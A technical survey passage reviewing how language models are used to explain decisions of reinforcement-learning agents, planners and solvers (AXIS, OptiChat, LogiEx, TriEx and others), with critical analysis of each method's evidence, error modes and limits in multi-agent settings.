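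Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, measure the fidelity of the explanation itself by turning the text back into rules. A user asks, for example, when an agent will tilt a mobile-phone antenna upwards. A language model translates the question into a database query, and a program groups the matching states and finds what each group has in common. A template then turns these shared conditions into an answer, such as "when interference is below medium and throughput is low". To test the answer, another program applies the conditions as rules and compares the resulting actions with the recorded ones.

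The language model in this system never writes the explanation. When Terra and colleagues tried three models on that task, the models left out some of the information and misdescribed some of the observations.

When the text described each quantity only as low or high, the rules matched 74.7% of the agents' actions, averaged over three standard control tasks and the antenna network. With five levels, from very low to very high, they matched 80.2%, but the text was longer and so took more effort to read. The researchers built and tested the rules on the same recorded data, so the rules might match fewer actions on new data.

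A single accuracy figure can hide poor results on rare actions. With two levels, the rules for the hill-climbing car matched 87.9% of its actions. But when Terra and colleagues calculated the percentage of cases the rules found for each action, the average was only 62.7%, so the rules did poorly on the rarer actions. With five levels, both figures were about 91.6%.

A surrogate that performs well does not necessarily copy the agent well. In the antenna network, the original agents earned a total reward of 11.08. Two-level rules that matched 70.4% of their actions earned 10.88, while more detailed rules that matched 80.2% earned only 10.10. The more detailed rules are therefore the better choice for explaining the agents, even though an engineer who wanted a readable replacement for them would pick the two-level rules.

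### Summarising many episodes

To show people how an agent behaves in general, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a short description of the agent's whole policy. A program first captions every step of dozens of episodes, recording, for instance, that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left and moves forward. GPT-4 Turbo then uses the captions to describe the agent's goals, habits and weaknesses.

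If the captions don't fit into one prompt, the system splits them up, summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. Because the model's answers vary, the system has it write several candidates. It then converts each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, ranks the candidates by their distance from the average, and keeps one from the middle of the ranking. This avoids both the blandest and the strangest candidate, but it can't remove a mistake that all the candidates share.

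Admoni and colleagues tested nine single-agent policies, seven in simple grid worlds and two in Crafter, a survival game similar to *Minecraft*. For eight of the nine, experts watched a two-minute video and wrote their own summaries. On average, the language model's summaries covered 84.0% of the experts' points, and the experts supported 83.9% of the model's points, with half credit for partial matches. In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to a highlights video, but the text did not make them significantly better at picking the right agent from three clips.

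Some of the summaries can be checked against how the researchers built the agents. One agent could see only a three-by-three window of squares, and its summary correctly described it as reacting only to nearby objects. The summary of a Crafter agent that chose every action at random was fluent but wrong. It described a poor survival strategy, though a random agent has no strategy, and called the agent's behaviour predictable. It also cited a lack of "learning from past failures" and "significant limitations in its decision-making".

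The experts gave this summary a precision of 92.9%, the highest of the eight they scored. The summary matches the video, in which the agent keeps failing to craft things and neglects its health. But the experts, too, saw only the agent's behaviour, so their agreement shows that the summary is a reasonable reading of that behaviour but can't show that it describes what produced the behaviour. Admoni's warning that fluent, abstract summaries are hard to check also applies when the checkers are experts.

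### Training the explainer

The methods so far use a language model without further training, or train it on good examples. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead trains it by reinforcement learning, rewarding explanations that let a reader work out what the agent did. The explainer receives the situation and the steps that led up to it but not the action, because otherwise it could earn the reward by restating the action. It therefore has to write an argument that leads to the right action.

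Asking people to read every training example would cost too much, so three small language models stand in for them. Each reads the situation and the explanation and gives a score to every possible action. The explainer earns a reward for each sentence, equal to the change in the real action's score when that sentence is added:

*r*ᵢ = *M*(*a* | context, sentences 1 to *i*) − *M*(*a* | context, sentences 1 to *i* − 1)

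Here *a* is the action the agent actually took and *M* is its score. There is a further reward of 1 at the end if *a* has the highest score.

The stand-in readers are not very reliable, so Yang and colleagues do not use their scores directly. They train a second model, a *rectified flow*, which learns to turn random noise into scores like those of the readers. They prove that this can cancel out some of the readers' errors. Under their assumptions, the distance between the flow's rewards and those of human readers is at most

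ε + *L* √|*A*| · |σ − σᵣ|

where ε is the flow's remaining fitting error, |*A*| is the number of possible actions, σᵣ is the size of the readers' errors, σ is the researchers' estimate of that size, and *L* is a constant that is often close to 1. With a good estimate the second term nearly disappears. Without the flow, the corresponding term is √|*A*| · σᵣ, which no amount of further fitting removes.

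The main version of this proof assumes that the readers' errors are random noise, spread evenly around what a person would think. If all three readers tend to assume sensible behaviour, as GPT-4 did with the rescue team, their errors share a direction, and the correction may not remove that bias.

The method works well by its own measure. In a set of *StarCraft* battles, where a team of units fights an opposing team, GPT-4o inferred the right action from 76.4% of the trained explainer's texts. The rate was 64.0% for a version trained directly on the stand-in readers' scores, 58.2% for one that had only imitated good examples, and 45.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini with no special training. Blanking out any direct statement of the action lowered the trained explainer's score by only 2.1 percentage points, so most of the texts contain an argument that points to the action. On household tasks that can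 require several robots to coordinate, the trained explainer's success rate was 70.2%, only slightly ahead of o3-mini's 67.7%. People tested the explanations only on mathematics questions.

The explainer is rewarded when the reader infers the correct action, even if the stated reason is wrong. If it writes that a unit retreated because it was badly hurt, and the unit retreated for some other reason, the reader still infers "retreat" and the explainer still gets its reward. Nearly a quarter of the *StarCraft* explanations also led GPT-4o to infer the wrong action. An operator who asks why robot 7 stopped could therefore receive an argument for why it should have kept going. That mistake would be easy to notice, and a program could filter it out before the operator saw it.

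### What the methods need and what they leave out

| Method | What it needs | What it discards | Tested with several agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in a prompt (Lu and colleagues) | A log and a description of the task | Steps outside the chosen stretch of the log | No |
| Log with input scores (Belouadah and colleagues) | Access to the agent's network | How the inputs worked together | No |
| Decision-tree path (Zhang and colleagues) | An agent that can respond to new states, and inputs with names (not images) | Anything the tree does not test, and all decisions where the tree disagrees | Yes, a medic and an engineer |
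| Text that converts to rules (Terra and colleagues) | A log of numerical inputs, and cut-offs for "low" and "high" | Exact values and rare situations | Yes, seven antennas that share one policy |
| Policy summary (Admoni and colleagues) | A captioning program for the environment | The details of individual decisions, and anything missing from the captions | No |
| Trained explainer (Yang and colleagues) | Example explanations, a language model that can be retrained, and a fixed list of actions | The action itself, while writing | Yes, *StarCraft* teams and household robots |

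A "yes" in the last column means only that several agents were present. None of these tests scored whether an explanation correctly described how one agent's choice depended on another's. The expert who marked the rescue explanations looked for the strategy and goal of a single agent, and the rules for the antennas could match every action without referring to a neighbouring antenna.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) builds explanations around relations between agents, but with templates instead of a language model. Each agent has its own policy and log, and the agents share no clock. A program merges the logs into a diagram that shows the order of the tasks and which agents did them. If the logs don't settle the order of two tasks, the diagram leaves it open and the template uses "may". In one explanation, task A must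 be finished before agents 2 and 4 can do task C, and task B may need to be finished too.

They applied this to teams of up to nine agents. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the robots acted so independently that the program found no definite conditions in the logs. Its answer to a "when" question listed 153 conditions, all stated with "may". A language model could turn that list into a short, readable paragraph only by choosing which conditions to mention, and the logs provide no basis for that choice.

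## How can the language model get its evidence from a simulator, planner or solver?

Rerunning the junction in a simulator can show what robot 7 would have done if robot 12 had not been in the way, which a log cannot show. Several recent explainers request such computations themselves, including Microsoft's, which requests them from its solver.

### Four commands for a simulator

The driving explainer of Gyevnár and colleagues is called AXIS, short for Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation. Its language model can send the simulator four commands:

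- `remove(1)` takes vehicle 1 out from the start and runs the scene again.
- `whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40)` makes vehicle 0 stay in its lane from time step 40 and shows how the others react.
- `add(start, goal)` puts in a new vehicle with a given position and destination.
- `what(1, 40)` looks up what vehicle 1 was doing at step 40, and changes nothing.

The simulated vehicles steer and accelerate 20 times a second, which produces long lists of numbers that language models read poorly. AXIS therefore uses *macro actions*, named manoeuvres such as "change left" or "stop". Each has a start condition, a small policy that carries it out, and an end condition. A lane change, for instance, can start only if the neighbouring lane is free, and ends when the vehicle is in that lane. A program matches the recorded steering and acceleration to these manoeuvres, so the language model can read that vehicle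 1 changed lanes. When the language model outputs a manoeuvre as an instruction, the simulator converts it into steering and acceleration.

A run starts when a user asks about one vehicle. The language model receives the question and a text description of the scene so far, then issues one command. The simulator rewinds or advances to the right moment, applies the change and runs until the scene ends. A program turns the result into text, which includes the vehicle's reward split into parts such as travel time and jolting. Using this text, the language model drafts an explanation and issues its next command. The cycle can run for up to ten rounds, but the language model can stop early and used about five on average. After a last prompt, it writes a final explanation based on the whole exchange.

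AXIS is based on a psychological theory that people choose which causes to mention by imagining variations on an event and picking out whatever keeps occurring with it. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drinking more than the tree, because in similar situations the car crashes whenever the driver is drunk. AXIS uses simulated variations instead of imagined ones.

In the paper's main example, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 from the left lane and brakes to turn off at a junction, where vehicle 2 is waiting. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane, and a user asks why.

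| Command | What the simulator returned | What the language model concluded |
|---|---|---|
| `what(1, 40)` | Vehicle 1 was changing to the right lane | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| `remove(1)` | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| `whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40)` | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have reduced safety, separation and efficiency |
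| `what(2, 60)` | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final explanation is that vehicle 1's lane change blocked vehicle 0's path and slowed it down. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrote that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space for vehicle 0 to overtake, which is close to the opposite of what happened.

The conclusion about vehicle 2 is weaker than the others because it comes from a lookup rather than an experiment. It is probably right, since vehicle 2 was only waiting to join the road, but running `remove(2)` would have tested it.

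### How well AXIS did

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles and asked 22 questions about them. Everyone drives sensibly in five of the scenarios, another vehicle behaves erratically in two, and a vehicle is hidden from view in three. Five language models answered the questions both with AXIS and from the initial description alone.

Another language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, judged the explanations. It rated correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing each explanation with an expert's account of the scenario. Its preference score, also from 1 to 5, combines ratings for completeness, satisfaction, detail and trustworthiness. The judge also used each explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and its next action, choosing from four options each time. The table uses the final figures from 2026, and each arrow runs from the result for the language model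 alone to the result for AXIS.

| Explainer | Preference | Correctness | Goal accuracy | Next-action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
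| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

Correctness rose for all five models, by between 0.23 and 0.64 points. The standard errors of these scores are around 0.3, so no single gain is convincing. The comparison was also uneven, which weakens the evidence from all five models improving.

AXIS writes a draft in every round, and the reported scores are for the draft with the best combination of preference and correctness. Identifying that draft requires the expert's account, which a deployed system would not have. The language model alone got only one attempt, and picking the best of about five drafts would tend to raise the score even if the simulator contributed nothing.

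An appendix to the 2025 preprint by Gyevnár and colleagues reports averages over all the drafts for each scenario. Weighting the scenarios by their number of questions gives a rough overall comparison. The gain stays about the same for GPT-4.1 (3.22 against 3.00) and grows for DeepSeek-V3 (3.30 against 2.64). It shrinks for o4-mini (3.85 against 3.59) and disappears for Llama (3.17 against 3.14) and DeepSeek-R1 (3.66 against 3.73). These averages are somewhat unfair to AXIS because they include drafts written after a single command. The final explanation, which is the one a user would read, probably scores between the average draft and the best.

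A smaller problem is that Gyevnár and colleagues chose what to include in the prompts by measuring correctness on three of the ten test scenarios. Another is that one of the expert accounts in the preprint has the vehicle changing lanes to the left, when it changed to the right.

Preference fell clearly for GPT-4.1 and Llama, and slightly for o4-mini. The judge often gave low marks to explanations without exact timings or distances, even though the prompt instructed the explainer to leave out raw position data. Human readers might not want those details, but no people rated the explanations, so it isn't clear whether they would agree with the judge.

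Llama's explanations without AXIS led the judge to the right next action on 6 of 22 questions, a score of 0.27, which is about what picking at random from four options would give. With no explanation, the judge scored 0.53. The standard errors are about 0.10 and 0.05, so the difference is probably more than chance, and it suggests that a bad explanation can be worse than none. AXIS raised Llama's score to 0.64, the largest improvement in the table, but only 0.11 of that gain, or roughly one standard error, is above the score with no explanation. The judge predicted actions slightly less accurately with AXIS explanations from either DeepSeek model than with no explanation.

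It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the experiments. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3, which used `remove` and `whatif` less, had the lowest correctness score. But that score is almost the same as GPT-4.1's, and DeepSeek-V3 improved on its own baseline more than any model except o4-mini. Perhaps several rounds of reading and redrafting help on their own. Giving the language model the same ten rounds without a simulator could settle this.

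### Which goals conflict?

A planner can supply a different kind of evidence, about what is possible. The family-afternoon assistant of Fouilhé and colleagues uses this kind of evidence. It has one planner and no interacting agents, but its method would suit a centrally planned warehouse.

Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both have to happen in the evening, so no plan includes both. A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although every proper subset has a plan that achieves it. The only one in this example is {cook, match}. The full set of three goals is also unsolvable, but it isn't minimal, because cooking and the match still conflict when shopping is removed.

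A *minimal correction set* is a set of goals that the parent can drop to make the rest achievable, with no goal in it that she could have kept. Here the minimal correction sets are {cook} and {match}. Every correction set has to include at least one goal from every conflict, and a program can use this to work out the minimal correction sets from the conflicts, or the reverse. If shopping also clashed with the match, the minimal correction sets would be {match} and {cook, shopping}.

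Suppose the current plan includes shopping and the match, and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The language model translates this into a "how" question about the goal "cook". A program then finds the correction sets that don't involve giving up cooking, removes from them any goals the plan doesn't achieve anyway, and returns {match}. The language model words this as advice to cancel the match.

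The system handles six types of question, which Fouilhé and colleagues collected by interviewing future users at a manufacturing company. Two apply when no plan exists: why there is none, and how to fix that. The other four are about a goal that the current plan leaves out: why it is missing, what would happen if the user insisted on it, whether it is possible, and how to achieve it. The first three of those four use the same computed conflicts and differ only in wording, so a language model that confuses them will still get the right evidence.

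These conflicts are exact for the task as the planner represents it, regardless of which plan it chose, so they don't explain that choice. In a warehouse, such a system could tell an operator that two orders can't both leave before noon, but not why the planner ranked robot 12 above robot 7.

The number of conflicts can also grow exponentially with the number of goals. The main task in the user study had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets. Any one relevant conflict is enough to answer a question, so the language model has to choose which to mention and how to summarise the rest.

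### Running the solver again

*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to an optimisation solver, again with no separate agents. The solver looks for decisions *x* that minimise a cost *c*ᵀ*x* within limits *Ax* ≤ *b*, such as a factory's capacity. OptiChat sorts questions into five kinds and has a ready-made function for four of them. For the fifth kind, "why not" questions, the language model writes code that forces the user's alternative into the problem, and the solver runs again. For example, when a user asks why the plan doesn't include a boiler or a furnace, the code requires at least one of them, and the answer is that the lowest cost would rise from $0.673 million to $1.329 million.

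Sensitivity questions can be answered with a standard result about linear problems. For limits *b* near their current values, the best cost is *y*ᵀ*b*, where *y* is the solution to a companion problem, which most solvers compute anyway. Each number in *y* is the change in cost from raising the corresponding limit by one unit. This holds only for small changes, and it fails when some decisions must be whole numbers, as in most problems of assigning tasks to robots. In that case, OptiChat asks the user for a specific change and runs the solver again.

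The 172 test questions cover 24 optimisation problems. The final version of *OptiChat* reports these results for OpenAI's o3, the best of the four models tested:

| Kind of question | What a program computes | Correct | Correct without the ready-made functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing ("How much capacity must we add to get any solution?") | The smallest loosening of the limits that allows a solution | 89.7% | 33.3% |
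| Retrieval ("Which aircraft fly this route?") | Values from the current solution | 97.4% | 84.6% |
| Sensitivity ("How does profit depend on orders?") | The change in the best result per unit of a limit | 94.4% | 0% |
| What-if ("What if the emissions limit falls by 10%?") | A new solution with changed inputs | 87.2% | 92.3% |
| Why-not ("Why not build a boiler?") | A new solution with the alternative forced in | 78.4% | Not applicable |

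Without the functions, the language model had to write code for every question. It did this well for what-if questions, which only require changing a number, but badly for the two kinds of question that need specialist techniques. Engineers who build such an explainer should probably write those functions themselves.

*Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system called Explainable Operations Research. Its language model edits the solver's code to match a what-if question, and can add, change or delete limits. With this system and one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo produced the right result for 95.3% of 300 questions, compared with 88.0% without the system.

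The system also measures how much the question changed the problem. It represents the old and new versions as graphs that link decisions to limits, then counts the edits needed to turn one graph into the other. Zhang and colleagues take a higher count to mean a larger impact on the decision. That seems doubtful, because loosening ten limits that the plan never reaches would take ten edits and leave the plan unchanged, while tightening a single limit could rule out every plan.

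### Reading the planner's own search

Rerunning a system shows how it responds to changes. A search-based planner also leaves a record of the options it considered. For example, Monte Carlo tree search stores the continuations it samples as branches of a tree, along with their results. LogiEx, the system presented in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025), takes its evidence from this tree. It explains how a planner assigns vehicles to passengers of a paratransit service, which runs trips on request.

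A language model sorts each question into one of 26 types and translates it into a logical statement, which a program checks against the planner's search tree. Some questions need a single value, such as a pick-up time, and others need an average over many branches. To compare two options, the program uses computation tree logic, which can express claims such as "on every branch where vehicle 3 takes this trip, a passenger arrives late". The language model then writes the answer from the result. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) describes an earlier version that used templates to write the answer.

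This evidence is closer to the decision than a rerun is, because the planner chose its action from these same branches. But in An and colleagues' test of 620 generated questions, only 72.1% of LogiEx's first answers with a GPT model passed an automatic check of factual consistency, compared with 42.3% for GPT-4o without the tree. The check may have wrongly failed some answers, but other failures presumably came from errors in translating the question into logic or the result into text.

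### What goes wrong when the evidence is exact

Most of the mistakes Fouilhé and colleagues found in how their assistant handled questions were routing errors. Sometimes the language model treated a new question as a follow-up and answered it from the earlier conversation, without running the planner's conflict analysis. The interface normally shows users its interpretation of their question before answering, so they can catch a misreading. It skips this step for follow-ups, so users don't get this check when the language model mistakes a new question for a follow-up.

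Better language models seem to make fewer mistakes that a program can detect. In OptiChat, 46.8% of GPT-4.1's errors were code that didn't run or calls to functions that didn't work, compared with 10% for o3. However, 65% of o3's errors were requests that ran normally but didn't match what the user meant, compared with 21.9% for GPT-4.1. Given the overall accuracies, that is roughly 12 such errors for o3 and 6 for GPT-4.1. These errors are more harmful to a user than a crash. Perhaps o3 produced working requests that didn't match the user's meaning for some questions on which GPT-4.1 crashed.

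One of the two worked examples in OptiChat's prompt contains an error of this type. The example question is why production cost shouldn't be larger than transportation cost. The code should force production cost above transportation cost and solve again, but the code Chen and colleagues printed forces production cost to be at or below transportation cost. The current plan already satisfies that constraint, so the solver would return the same best cost, and a user could easily conclude that the alternative costs nothing extra.

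Choosing the right experiment is also hard when an agent behaves strangely. In one AXIS scenario, vehicle 1 stops at a junction as if to give way, then drives straight on and collides with vehicle 0, which is turning. The language models mostly ignored the erratic driving and never used `whatif` to make a vehicle behave irrationally. GPT-4 similarly assumed that the rescue team would be rescuing people. The prompt warned the language models that vehicles might be hidden from view, but when this happened, they either missed the hidden vehicle or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden. Llama sometimes removed a vehicle that had nothing to do with its earlier experiments and then based its next draft on that result alone.

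Sometimes the explainer can't run the experiment it needs. All the AXIS commands concern vehicles, and none repeats the same scene with a different random draw. Suppose robot 7 waited because the warehouse's repair step happened to process robot 12 first. After `remove(12)`, robot 7 would cross without stopping, and the explainer would write that robot 7 had waited for robot 12. This is true, but it doesn't explain why robot 7 waited rather than robot 12. Running the unchanged junction 20 times with different random orders would show that either robot could have waited. Removing robots one at a time can also miss causes that only have an effect in combination.

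The language model can also add information that the solver didn't supply when it explains the result. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a user asks what happens if an airline limits itself to 15 aircraft of one type and 30 of another. The solver finds that the cost rises from $200,000 to $215,000. The language model reports this correctly, but adds possible reasons for the limits (maintenance availability or cost) and rates the impact at around 8 out of 10, none of which came from the solver. Experts gave the system's explanations an average of about 9.4 out of 10, but they rated only the cases where the solver's result was right.

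The OptiChat paper reports no hallucinations in the wording once the language model had chosen the right function and inputs. But the automatic scoring of those questions checks only that choice, not the text. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a manager asks why the plan needs two recovery centres for returned goods. The solver finds no solution with one centre. OptiChat reports this and adds that a single centre might lack the capacity. It could have checked this reasonable guess with its tool for finding the smallest set of limits that can't all hold at once. A program could also compare each claim in a draft with the solver's output before the user sees it.

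### When the simulator is unlike the world

AXIS assumes a simulator that approximates both the physical world and the policies of all the agents. This was easy to provide in the experiments because the driving scenarios were themselves simulated. The results therefore don't show how good the explanations would be for cars on a real road, where nobody has the human drivers' policies and a model has to approximate them. If that model makes drivers more cautious than they are, `whatif` will show them braking when they would not, and the explainer's account will be wrong about real traffic even if it reports the simulator's output accurately.

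A warehouse is an easier case in this respect, because the engineers can run the real planner inside the simulator. The real floor may still differ from the simulated one. For example, a robot might stop because of a dropped box or a late message. Gyevnár and colleagues say it is unclear how AXIS would scale to warehouse routing, which may involve far more than five agents.

Planners and solvers have the same weakness, because they work from a description that someone wrote. Cooking and the match conflict because the description puts both in the evening and has only one parent to do them. If a neighbour could drive the children, there would be no conflict, but the description doesn't include a neighbour. The manager's second recovery centre may likewise appear necessary only because a capacity figure is out of date.

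Engineers can catch some of these mismatches by replaying the scene without changing anything. If robot 7 waited in the log but crosses freely in the replay, either the simulator lacks whatever made it wait or chance played a part. The system shouldn't offer explanations from that simulator until someone has found out which. A replay that matches the log is reassuring, but the simulator can still be wrong about what robot 7 would do with robot 12 gone.

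## What is harder to explain when several agents decide together?

When several agents decide together, the outcome often depends on a combination of their choices. Removing one robot from a simulated scene shows whether the outcome depended on that robot, but testing robots one at a time can miss the effect of a combination or give a wrong answer. Joint decisions are also harder to explain because agents may observe different things, act on guesses about one another, or have different goals.

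### Two corridors with the same scores

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry an order through a corridor where robots 7 and 12 have both stopped, and the order arrives late. If the corridor is narrow, either stopped robot alone would block it. If the corridor is wide, the delivery robot can get past one stopped robot but not two.

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, is a common way to divide credit or blame within a group. It starts with nobody present, adds the members one at a time, notes how much the result changes when each one joins, and averages those changes over every possible order of joining. Let *v*(*S*) be the result when only the members in *S* are present. In a group *N* of *n* members, the share of member *i* is

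φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ], summed over all *S* ⊆ *N* without *i*

Here *v* is 1 if the order is late and 0 if it is on time. In the narrow corridor, whichever robot joins first causes the delay and the other adds nothing. In the wide corridor, the delay appears only when the second robot joins. Each robot joins first in one of the two possible sequences and second in the other, so each robot's share is one half in both corridors.

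| Robots stopped in the corridor | Narrow corridor | Wide corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | On time | On time |
| Robot 7 only | Late | On time |
| Robot 12 only | Late | On time |
| Both | Late | Late |
| Shapley share of each robot | ½ | ½ |
| Does removing one robot prevent the delay? | No | Yes |

An explainer given only the shares would give the same explanation for both corridors, for example that robots 7 and 12 were equally responsible for the delay. Moving robot 7 in response would end the delay in the wide corridor but have no effect in the narrow one.

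Removing robots one at a time, as AXIS can, could lead an explainer to conclude that neither robot mattered in the narrow corridor, because neither removal changes the result there. A score for the pair, *v*(both) − *v*(7 only) − *v*(12 only) + *v*(neither), distinguishes the two corridors because it is −1 in the narrow one and +1 in the wide one. The safest evidence is probably the full table, which takes four simulation runs to produce.

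### Sensible moves and a bad result

Suppose robots 7 and 12 enter a warehouse corridor from opposite ends. Each robot's sensors cover only its own end, so each policy makes a sensible choice to drive in, and the robots block each other in the middle. "The way ahead was clear" is a true explanation of either move, but it doesn't explain the deadlock, which neither policy selected. An explainer with a map of the whole warehouse could also mislead the operator by writing that robot 7 drove in although robot 12 was approaching, when robot 7 could not detect robot 12. The explainer therefore needs evidence of what each robot observed, as well as where everything was.

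Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure in a similar way. The agents' choices are incompatible and the team does badly, although each agent takes the action that its own network rates highest. Their method, DisQ, looks for such failures in teams that share one reward. Each agent's network estimates *Q*, the total reward to expect after a given action. Because the reward is shared, the agents' highest estimates should roughly agree. If one network predicts 100 and another predicts 20 for the same situation, at least one of them is probably wrong. DisQ adds up the disagreements between all pairs of agents:

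*D*(*s*) = Σ | max *Q*ᵢ − max *Q*ⱼ |, summed over all pairs *i*, *j*

DisQ then runs the agents only from starting states *s* where *D*(*s*) exceeds a threshold, about one in ten. Gross and colleagues counted a run as a failure if its reward fell in roughly the worst 5% of rewards from random starting states. In one game, an agent that can speak but not move has to guide an agent that can move but not speak. When the two agents had separate networks, 11.4% of the random starting states that DisQ selected led to failure. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new starting states from the ones with the worst results, had a failure rate of 10.8% alone and 22.7% with DisQ.

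DisQ did not help in every setting. When three agents sharing one network had to cover three landmarks, the random starts DisQ selected led to failure less often than unselected ones (3.4% against 5.0%). It made no difference in a game where starting positions barely affect the result. A low reward also doesn't prove that the agents miscoordinated, since one of them may have played badly.

An explainer could use these estimates as evidence, but an operator would learn from them only that the agents' predictions conflict. In the speaking game, the speaker knows the target and the listener has to be told, so their estimates may differ even if both networks have learned well.

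### When interests conflict

A Shapley value divides one shared result among the agents, but many systems have no such result. For example, two companies that use the same warehouse each want their own orders out first, but both lose if the corridor jams. Game theorists call this a *mixed-motive game*, because the agents compete but also gain from some cooperation. In *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2025), Orner, Maksimov and colleagues consider Shapley values insufficient for such games and use simulations to produce other evidence. They show users arrows on a map and coloured tables of numbers, and don't use a language model as the explainer.

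The main example is *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven powers compete for territory, in a version where the players cannot talk. Suppose a player wants to understand a move by Austria. A program fixes that move, simulates the next turn many times while the other six players follow their usual policies, and averages the result for each player. If the move raises Turkey's average and lowers Italy's, it looks friendly to Turkey and hostile to Italy. The same simulations show what each other player is most likely to do.

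Another method fixes nothing and computes how strongly each pair of players' results correlate across the simulations. A value near 1 means the two tend to do well together, and a value near −1 means one tends to gain when the other loses. When an experienced player labeled friends and enemies on 30 boards, the correlations matched the enemy labels fairly well, scoring 0.74 out of 1, where a random ranking scores 0.55. They matched the friend labels only slightly better than chance (0.66 against 0.58). Correlations can also mislead about causes. If Turkey and Italy both do badly whenever Russia does well, their results will rise and fall together even if they never cooperate.

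In one of two user studies, Orner and colleagues analysed answers from 23 people who knew the rules of *Diplomacy*. Each person saw three boards with two possible strategies, and rated their willingness to choose each strategy before and after an explanation. When the explanation combined the averages, the correlations and the likely moves, 65% raised their rating of the strategy with the higher expected result and nobody lowered it. After the same explanation, 41% gave a higher rating for how well they understood the effects on friends and enemies. When the explanation gave only the likely moves, 23% rated their understanding higher, which was not a significant change.

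The other study used a game in which three GPT-4 agents exchange private messages, then each declare the other two guilty or innocent of a robbery. The 33 participants in the analysis were graduate students in computer science. After they saw the averages and correlations, their choice moved towards the message with the higher expected result in 73% of cases. Their view of which agent was friendlier shifted as the researchers had predicted in 59% of cases, and their rating of their own understanding rose in 30%.

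These results show that people followed the explanations. The "better" strategy or message was the one with the higher expected result, which is what the averages show. A participant who simply trusted the display would therefore appear to have improved. Neither study tested what people do when the explanation is wrong.

The likely moves were also unreliable for the GPT-4 agents. Orner and colleagues found them by having each agent always pick its most probable next word, which sometimes led to outcomes that were improbable under a more varied setting. Partly for this reason, they left this kind of evidence out of the second study.

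### Decisions that depend on beliefs about others

Robot 7 might enter a corridor only because it expects robot 12 to give way, as similar robots always have. In a trained network, that expectation is spread across thousands of numbers, and nobody can easily read or change it. Agents that are language models can write their expectations down, which makes those expectations easier to test.

In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against one another and against simple programs with fixed strategies. The agents explain their own moves, without a separate explainer. Before each move, an agent states its reasons and commits to an action. It also keeps a numerical profile of each opponent's traits, such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance, and updates it during play. Auditors (a set of fixed rules and several language models) then check the reasons,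 profiles and actions against facts from the game, such as the betting odds.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the profiles affect play by changing one trait in a profile and keeping the rest of the situation the same, 50 times for each model and direction of change. The agents chose a different action in about a quarter of cases, and nearly nine in ten of the shifts went in the expected direction. An explanation that mentions only the agent's cards and the size of the pot can therefore leave out a trait that affected the decision.

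Before the dealer revealed any shared cards, most of the stated reasons agreed with the action and the facts of the game. Afterwards, far more of them contradicted those facts or left out relevant beliefs. *TriEx* calls the consistent explanations faithful, but consistency is a weaker standard than reflecting what determined the decision, because an agent can invent a reason that happens to fit the odds.

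The words in a profile can also mean different things to different agents. The models soon ranked their opponents similarly for aggressiveness, which shows directly in the betting, but their rankings for risk tolerance diverged. An operator who reads that robot 12 is "cautious" may take the word to mean something quite different from what the number behind it measures.

The language-model auditors also had difficulty with fine distinctions. At least 94% of the time, they correctly judged whether a profile overestimated or underestimated a trait. But when they scored how well a profile fitted an opponent's behaviour, the correlation between their scores and the measured behaviour ranged from 0.12 to 0.72, depending on the model.

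### What an explanation can give away

Explaining one agent's decision often reveals facts about another. In the ride-sharing example of Kraus and colleagues, telling Bob why the taxi dropped Alice off first could reveal when she teaches. If two companies share a warehouse, one would learn its rival's deadline from the explanation "robot 7 waited because robot 12's order was due at 2:15."

If users can ask counterfactual questions, they can work out the other company's deadline even when the explanations never state it. Suppose the system gives priority to the earlier deadline. An employee of the first company could ask whether robot 7 would have gone first if its own order had been due at 2:00. If she keeps asking about the midpoint of the remaining range, each truthful answer halves that range, and eight answers narrow four hours to less than a minute.

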